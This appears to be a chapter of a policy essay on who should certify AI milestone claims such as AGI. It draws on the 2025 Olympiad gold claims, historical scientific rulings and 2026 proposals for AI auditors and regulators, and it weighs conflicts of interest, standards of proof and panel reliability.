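The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days. Each is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's problems. Both models solved five problems and scored 35, the minimum for gold, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Astonishing’: AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold Medals*.

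Only Google had officially entered. Olympiad coordinators graded its answers by the criteria they used for students, and the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. According to Analytics India Magazine, he called the solutions "astonishing in many respects". OpenAI tried the problems on its own and asked three former medalists to grade the answers. The medalists graded independently and then agreed on every score.

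OpenAI published the proofs, and its graders may well have been right. But they didn't have the organizers' private marking guidelines, and Thang Luong, who led Google's team, argued that nobody could claim a medal without them. As a competitor he had a motive to say so, but the score was close enough to the cutoff to support his concern. If the official graders had taken off one point for a gap in an argument, OpenAI's model would have had 34 points and a silver medal.

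OpenAI chose all three of the medalists who graded its model. It could easily have avoided this weakness by letting the organizers or a rival choose one of them, much as a third party fills one committee seat in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. A developer that hasn't entered a contest also doesn't have to tell anyone if its model does badly. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI tried the Olympiad problems only after seeing how the model did on related tasks.

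OpenAI also announced its result first, on Saturday, July 19, shortly after the closing ceremony. Google waited until Monday. Willison quotes the companies' differing accounts of what the organizers had wanted. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the Olympiad's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony. Others thought the required wait was a week or ten days, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*.

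One coordinator wrote, in a message that spread online, that the jury and coordinators generally considered OpenAI's early announcement "rude and inappropriate". The organizers could do nothing about it because OpenAI had never entered or agreed to any rules. By Monday, when Google published its certified result, OpenAI's had already been in the news for two days. An adjudicator of AGI would have the same problem with any developer that preferred its own judges, unless a contract or law gave the official ruling consequences.

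The organizers who certified results said they could confirm that a proof was correct but not how much computing a model had used, whether people had helped it, or whether it could repeat the result. OpenAI said its model had worked under student conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*), but outsiders had to take its word for that. To certify the conditions as well, the organizers would have had to run the models themselves, as the ARC Prize Foundation does.

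### Definition by vote: planets and the Anthropocene

In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body beyond Pluto that seemed at the time to be slightly larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, Eris had a good claim to be one too. The International Astronomical Union, which names objects in space, had no definition of a planet and had to write one.

A seven-member committee of the International Astronomical Union proposed to count as a planet any round body that orbits a star and isn't a moon of a planet. This would have immediately raised the number of planets from nine to twelve, with more to follow. Members meeting in Prague in August 2006 objected, and the union rewrote the proposal in about a week. On August 24, members voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighborhood of its orbit.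 Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies.

Fewer than 5% of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted, because they had to be in the room to do so. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, attacked both the turnout and the definition, and some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet, but textbooks switched to eight planets. The argument had started because Eris seemed to be wider than Pluto. Later measurements showed that Pluto is slightly wider, but this didn't affect its classification because size was not one of the conditions.

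In March 2024, the responsible subcommission of geologists voted 12 to 4 against recognizing a new epoch shaped by human activity, the Anthropocene. A working group set up in 2009 had proposed 1952 as its start, marked by plutonium that hydrogen bomb tests had left in the mud of a Canadian lake. The subcommission's chair challenged the vote on procedural grounds, but the international union of geologists upheld it.

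The opponents accepted that the plutonium was there and that people had changed the planet, but many thought the change had begun thousands of years earlier with farming and had come at different times in different places. Some preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", which needs no single starting date. It is also hard to set a single starting date for Brockman's "AGI era".

A panel asked whether a system is AGI might reasonably answer, as the geologists did, that the change is real but has no precise beginning. That answer would have been of little use under the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, but a contract could allow for it by setting a fallback date that applies if the panel declines to name one.

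### What the accepted rulings had in common

| Case | Judge | When the judge or sponsor wrote the standard | Time to a ruling | What went wrong | Did people accept the ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New elements | Experts appointed by two scientific unions | After the early claims, but before those for elements 110 to 118 | 33 years for the name of element 104; two to four years for later panels | Laboratories refereed findings about their own discoveries in 2015 | The laboratories resisted until 1997 but have mostly accepted later rulings |
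| Longitude | A government board that included astronomers | 1714, with new conditions in 1765 | 11 years after the first sea trial of H4 | A supporter of a rival method tested the watch, and the board asked for more after it succeeded | Harrison did not, and Parliament paid him |
| Clay prizes | A private institute | Before any claim | About seven years for the Poincaré conjecture | The process is slow and secret | Mathematicians did, though Perelman refused the money |
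| 2025 Olympiad | Official coordinators for Google, and OpenAI's chosen graders for OpenAI | Before the contest, but OpenAI's graders lacked the official guidelines | Days | OpenAI announced a medal without official grading | Yes for Google, while OpenAI's claim to a medal was disputed |
| Planets | A vote of astronomers | After the discovery of Eris | About a year | Few members voted, on a text rewritten in days | Mostly, though some planetary scientists use another definition |

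People accepted a ruling most readily when the judge had written the standard before seeing the claim. The 1991 criteria caused years of argument when the unions applied them to old experiments, but much less when applied to new ones. The Clay and Olympiad cases fit this pattern too, and Harrison lost trust in the board when its conditions changed. Five hand-picked cases can't prove that the timing was responsible, and the stakes also differed, since Harrison was arguing over a fortune and the laboratories mainly wanted credit.

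Evidence that outsiders could check also helped. Mathematicians can read a proof, and a rival laboratory can try to make the same element. Speed seems to have mattered less, since people trusted both the Olympiad's ruling on Google's answers, which took days, and the Clay Institute's decision on Perelman's proof, which took years.

The planet vote is the exception because it changed the textbooks even though its standard was new and its turnout was tiny. Astronomers already relied on the International Astronomical Union to name things, and hardly anyone lost money when Pluto stopped being a planet. No organization has similar authority over the term "AGI", and a ruling on it could move far more money.

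The disputes over chemical elements offer the best procedure for judging AGI claims, but that procedure depended above all on a shared definition. Physicists argued about whether Dubna or Berkeley had made element 104, but they agreed that such an element was possible and that it would have 104 protons. Protons come in whole numbers, so there were no borderline cases. Researchers have no comparable agreement about AGI. An AGI panel could copy the working parties' rules on raw data, conflicts of interest and comments, but it couldn't apply them until someone chose a definition.

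An element is also the same in every laboratory that makes it, while a developer can change or withdraw a model before anyone repeats the test. Mistakes about elements also have minor consequences. The unions have decided that an element keeps its name even if someone later proves that another laboratory found it first, whereas a company that lost its revenue share because of a mistaken AGI ruling would expect to get the money back.

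Those who judge AI claims could still do as the unions did and discuss what evidence they would accept before anyone claims a milestone. Hofmann and colleagues discuss in detail what would count as evidence for elements 119 and 120, which nobody had yet made. It is too late to do this for the AGI claims of September 2026, but not for a higher capability level that no developer has yet claimed.

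## Setting up an independent certifier

The two scientific unions could set criteria for the next chemical elements because they already existed and physicists accepted their authority. No such body exists for AI. Developers, researchers and legislators proposed several during 2026, most of which would judge whether a model is safe or dangerous. None of the bodies in the five main proposals would rule on whether a system is AGI.

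### The proposals so far

| Proposal | Who appoints the judges | Who pays | What they certify | Force of the verdict | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | The US government would set it up, with independent experts on the board | Mostly the industry | That a frontier model has passed safety tests | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US | A proposal |
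| AVERI's frontier audits | Normally the developer, which hires the auditor | Normally the developer | A developer's safety and security practices | None, unless a law or contract requires an audit | A published framework |
| State-licensed verification organizations | A state agency or attorney general | Probably the developers that hire them | That an AI system meets risk standards | Voluntary, in the version its supporters promote | A bill passed by California's legislature, a study in Virginia, a bill in Ohio |
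| MONITOR Act | A new federal regulator | Probably developers | That an advanced model is fit for release | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government, which would supply the evaluators | Probably taxpayers | That a model meets government safety standards | The commerce secretary could block a release | A discussion draft in the House |

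Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body like FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that the body pick benchmarks and call any model that reaches certain scores "Frontier-class". The developer of such a model would share it up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and other dangers. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

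The "Frontier-class" label is a ruling on a capability level, but not on AGI. Hassabis also defines AGI in the essay but doesn't ask the new body to decide when a system has reached it. He hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman and Satya Nadella praised the idea, as Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

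Miles Brundage, who made the ten-task bet with Gary Marcus, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI developers. The institute's framework, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines four assurance levels. In a Level 1 audit, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors examine one system through its programming interface and review limited private information. A Level 2 audit takes at least months. The auditors interview staff, read unredacted safety cases, see samples of the training logs, and can examine a model with its safeguards removed.

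These levels measure how confident an auditor can be, not how capable the AI system is, so a weak model could receive a higher-level audit than a very powerful one.

Several states are considering independent verification organizations, private assessors that would need a state license or designation. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes California's version, which could become the first in the country. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 813*, the bill would give a state agency until January 1, 2028, to take the required steps toward selecting and regulating the organizations. Each organization would report annually, starting at least 12 months after its designation, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

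Ohio's House Bill 628 would have the attorney general license the assessors and was still in a House committee in May, according to the bill's page on the Ohio House site. Virginia's governor signed a law in April that only orders a study of whether such a system is feasible, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

Three bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would set up a licensing system in which private verification organizations test models, and each model needs approval before release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Like MONITOR, FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers,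 but it would set no binding federal safety standards.

SAFE would also let the government require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Someone would have to measure that rate, and the result could depend heavily on the method, as METR's varying estimates for Anthropic showed.

Two other bills come closer to a ruling on a general level of intelligence, though for superintelligence rather than AGI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence (MIRI, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Enforcing that ban would require deciding which systems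 count as superintelligence.

Outside auditors may start work before Congress votes on any of this. On September 29, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House accord on superintelligence. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they face no penalty for missing that deadline. The companies also promised to set up independent committees by the end of January to review their compliance with the accord. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage, adds that nobody had fully defined the "key areas" that the companies' new internal controls must monitor.

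### Remit and appointment

Anyone designing a certifier must first decide what it will rule on. A ruling on AGI would answer the question the public asks, and contracts could refer to it. But the certifier would have to choose a definition of AGI before testing anything, and anyone who preferred another definition would have a reason to reject the result. Whether a system has dangerous capabilities is a narrower question, and governments already want it answered.

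An auditor could instead check whether a developer does what it has promised. Such audits need no new standard, so they could start quickly, but a developer that promised little would pass easily. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other organizations asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They also wanted mandatory audits.

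Deciding who appoints the judges partly involves a tradeoff between authority and expertise. A government can give its appointees the power to demand evidence and block a release. But it can also replace them if it dislikes their findings, and an administration that wants to beat China in AI may not welcome a critical verdict. Developers know who the best evaluators are, but they would be choosing who evaluates them. Hassabis would reserve board seats for independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he doesn't specify who would pick them.

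The government, a scientific academy and the developers could each nominate some members, with fixed terms ending in different years, so that no single group would control the certifier. Foreign developers might still object to a body that only Americans had appointed. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that China wants a global organization open to all countries, and notes that access to the US market is the only reason Hassabis gives foreign companies to comply.

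### Money and conflicts of interest

Hassabis wants most of the money to come from industry because testing large models requires expensive computing and staff whom developers also want to hire. Public funding would end the certifier's financial dependence on industry, but a legislature can cut the budget. Having a developer pay its auditor directly is the simplest arrangement and the easiest to corrupt, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

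Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much the central pool contributed.

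A similar pool for AI would be affordable. A 0.1% levy would raise about $50 million a year from OpenAI alone, which has annualized revenue of about $50 billion. METR's study of Anthropic needed only a small team, though a certifier that ran its own tests would also have large computing bills.

Conflict-of-interest rules can require people to disclose an interest, step aside from a case or give up the interest. A complete ban is the easiest to enforce, but it would exclude many of the best evaluators, since they have often worked for a developer. The ARC Prize Foundation has a reasonable compromise, which bars people with an interest in a lab from decisions about it. A certifier could also make its staff wait before joining a company they had examined, and its rules should cover bets as well as shares and jobs. Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI and has his bet with Marcus, so he would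 have to stay out of any ruling on AGI.

### Proof, access and deadlines

The right standard of proof depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $100 million, and failing to require them for a dangerous model would cost $900 million. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, requiring the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $100 million, while leaving them out has an expected cost of *p* × $900 million. These are equal when *p* is 10%, so the certifier should require safeguards whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%.

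When a payment between two companies depends on the verdict, wrongly ruling that AGI has arrived costs one company as much as the opposite mistake costs the other, so "more likely than not" is a natural standard. A public announcement that AGI has arrived might call for a much stricter standard, because an early mistake would be hard to correct and waiting a few more months would do little harm. One certifier could apply different standards, provided that it stated in each ruling which one it had used.

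A certifier also needs a legal or contractual right to the evidence it relies on. Developers understandably prefer to release a model's details only when they choose, but METR's dependence on Anthropic's permission showed the weakness of that arrangement. The voluntary review in Hassabis's plan would cover models before release, so it could miss one that a developer kept for internal use. MIRI similarly criticizes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for not requiring companies to disclose models before training them or using them internally. The main argument for putting SAFE's evaluators inside the companies is that they would see a model before the companies use it internally.

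Deadlines protect developers from a slow certifier, but what happens when the certifier misses a deadline matters as much as how long the deadline is. OpenAI has proposed mandatory federal testing in which the evaluator can't block a release and the developer may go ahead if the evaluator runs out of time. As the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the strength of such a requirement depends on the agency's capacity to keep up. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, an understaffed agency could delay every model in the country. A compromise would be to start the review period only when the developer had supplied everything on a published list, and to allow a limited release to trusted users if the certifier needed an extension.

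Hassabis's 30-day timetable would be enough for a Level 1 audit on AVERI's scale but not for a Level 2 audit. A certifier could test the finished model within those 30 days, while a separate team studied the company's practices throughout the year.

### Dissent, appeals and stale tests

Publishing dissenting opinions would show readers where the evidence was weak, and a dissenter might be the first to notice a flaw that later proved serious. The losing side would also quote the dissent for years, but that is an acceptable drawback for a public ruling. The parties to a contract still need a single answer, so their panel could publish the dissent while making the majority's verdict binding.

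An appeal can correct errors but can also become another way to delay. One option is to follow FINRA, where a stockbroker can challenge a disciplinary decision internally, then before the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally in federal court. However, an AI company might release two new models before a case reached court. A faster procedure would send appeals to a second panel and limit them to specific errors, such as testing the wrong version of a model or failing to disclose a conflict of interest. Safeguards should remain in place during an appeal, because removing them too early could do more damage than keeping them a little too long.

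Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every three months and replacing any that models have mastered. Without updates, the certifier would soon be unable to tell strong models apart. But a developer could complain that the requirements had changed, as John Harrison did over his watch. To avoid this, the certifier could announce each new test before it took effect, apply it only to models submitted afterward, and run the old and new versions together for a while.

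If the body keeps raising the thresholds for "Frontier-class" as the best models improve, a model could qualify in January and fall below them by December without changing. It would then be exempt from testing, even though a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer because a better one exists. Thresholds for danger should therefore stay fixed unless defenses improve. A moving threshold makes more sense for awarding the prestige that Hassabis expects the label to carry.

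### Five judges and one set of evidence

It is tempting to make a panel more reliable by adding members. Suppose that each of five judges has an 80% chance of being right and that their mistakes are independent. A majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

The total is about 94%, much better than any one judge.

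Now suppose that all five judges rely on the same test results, and that there is a 20% chance that these results mislead all of them. The majority is then right only when the results are sound and most of the judges read them correctly, which happens about 75% of the time (0.8 × 94%). Adding judges who rely on the same results can't raise this above 80%.

| Panel | Chance that the majority is right |
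|---|---|
| Five judges, shared evidence | 75% |
| Eleven judges, the same evidence | 79% |
| A thousand judges, the same evidence | 80% |
| Five judges, with the chance of misleading evidence cut to 10% | 85% |
| Five judges, two independent sets of evidence | 90% |

The last row assumes that each set has a 20% chance of being misleading, and that the judges can work out which one is wrong when the two conflict. Both sets would then be misleading only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the judges could not tell which set was wrong and declined to rule in those cases, they would give no answer 32% of the time and be right in about 89% of the remaining cases.

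GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness was misleading. Five experts who read that score would probably all have underestimated what Sol could do in ordinary use. A second team testing Sol with its own harness might have found the problem.

A certifier with a limited budget should pay for a second team of testers before a sixth judge. The second team would need its own tasks and software, and it should not see the first team's results until it had finished. Two teams that both used the developer's figures would not be independent, even if they shared nothing else.

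If the evidence were sound, requiring four votes out of five instead of a simple majority would cut the panel's chance of certifying an unqualified system from about 6% to less than 1%. It would also cut the chance of certifying a qualified system from 94% to 74%. The stricter rule might suit an announcement of AGI but not a safety test, where failing to recognize a dangerous model is the worse mistake.

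These percentages are illustrations. Nobody knows how often experts would be right about AGI, and without an agreed definition it isn't clear what being right would mean.

### Capture, false precision and delay

Critics of outside certification often point to credit rating agencies. Companies that issue bonds pay an agency to rate those bonds, so an agency that gives low ratings may lose business to a more generous competitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating, triple-A, to thousands of securities built from risky home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

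AI certifiers could be even more dependent on their clients. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so a private verifier that served all of them would lose about a fifth of its clients by offending one. A law that required every developer to hire a licensed verifier would guarantee demand for certificates, but each developer would still prefer the most lenient verifier. If MONITOR and the state bills let developers choose their verifier, that preference is a serious weakness in them.

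The best remedy is to stop developers from choosing or directly paying their examiners, as in the Gujarat experiment. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to issuers, but the final law replaced it with a study and regulators never adopted it. The industry can therefore weaken this remedy too. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) accused Anthropic of something similar in October, when a bill it had circulated to lawmakers leaked. He argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

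A strong argument for SAFE's approach is that government evaluators would not need to win clients. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that, because there are so few frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. But an evaluator who works inside a company for years may come to see its problems as its managers do, and may hope for a job there. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce this risk, but they would know each company less well.

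The mortgage ratings also show how a simple label can hide a doubtful assumption. The agencies assumed in their models that a nationwide fall in house prices was very unlikely, so they greatly underestimated how many loans might default at the same time. A certificate that called a system "AGI" or "safe" could hide similar assumptions about the harness, the tasks or the people in the comparison. The certifier can address this by publishing the test conditions and a range of uncertainty, and by being willing to return a verdict of "not determined". News reports would probably still quote only the label, as many did with Astra's 99.9%.

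The objection about delay is strongest against the slower bills. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. AI models mastered ARC-AGI-3 in less than a third of that time, so the rules could be out of date before anyone applied them. SAFE addresses the delay by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bill's sponsors describe these powers as "targeted" and meant for a serious and immediate danger.

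Letting the developer rule first on individual models would avoid most of the delay, but only if the developer errs on the side of caution. It doesn't help if the developer wrongly concludes that a model is harmless and releases it, so when a model is anywhere near a threshold, the outside judge should confirm a finding of "not dangerous" before it takes effect.

### Ruling on narrow, dated capabilities

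A certifier could avoid the dispute over definitions by not using the word "AGI" and ruling only on whether a particular system could do a particular task on a particular date. A bill from Representative George Whitesides takes this approach to AI systems that conduct AI research. According to his office, the bill would direct federal evaluators to test how well a model does such research by itself and would let them ask developers how much work AI completes without human review.

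A certificate of this kind might state that on December 1, 2026, a named model with a named harness completed 160 of 200 unseen programming jobs, each of which takes a skilled person about a day, at an average cost of $50 per job. The success rate is 80%, but with 200 jobs the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If a contract required strong evidence of a success rate above 80%, the model would need to complete about 170 of the 200 jobs. The certificate would lapse when the developer changed the model or harness.

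Another laboratory could repeat this test with different jobs of the same kind. The certifier would need programming experts, but no theory of intelligence. The parties to a contract could choose the capabilities that mattered to them. A new certificate would not contradict an old one, because each would include its date and conditions.

The hard part is choosing which abilities to test. A model could pass every test and still fail at something important that nobody had thought to include, or be dangerous because it combined abilities that seemed harmless separately. Testing a hundred abilities would reduce this risk but cost more, and some people would add up the results and claim that the total showed AGI.

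Narrow rulings also can't replace the general term everywhere. OpenAI's charter defines the company's mission in terms of AGI, and Sanders's ban depends on the meaning of superintelligence. Legislators could rewrite such a ban as a list of prohibited abilities, such as designing a more capable successor without human help. But developers would then have a reason to build systems that stopped just short of each item. A regulator could set the limits well below the level it considered dangerous, but that would also prohibit some safe systems.
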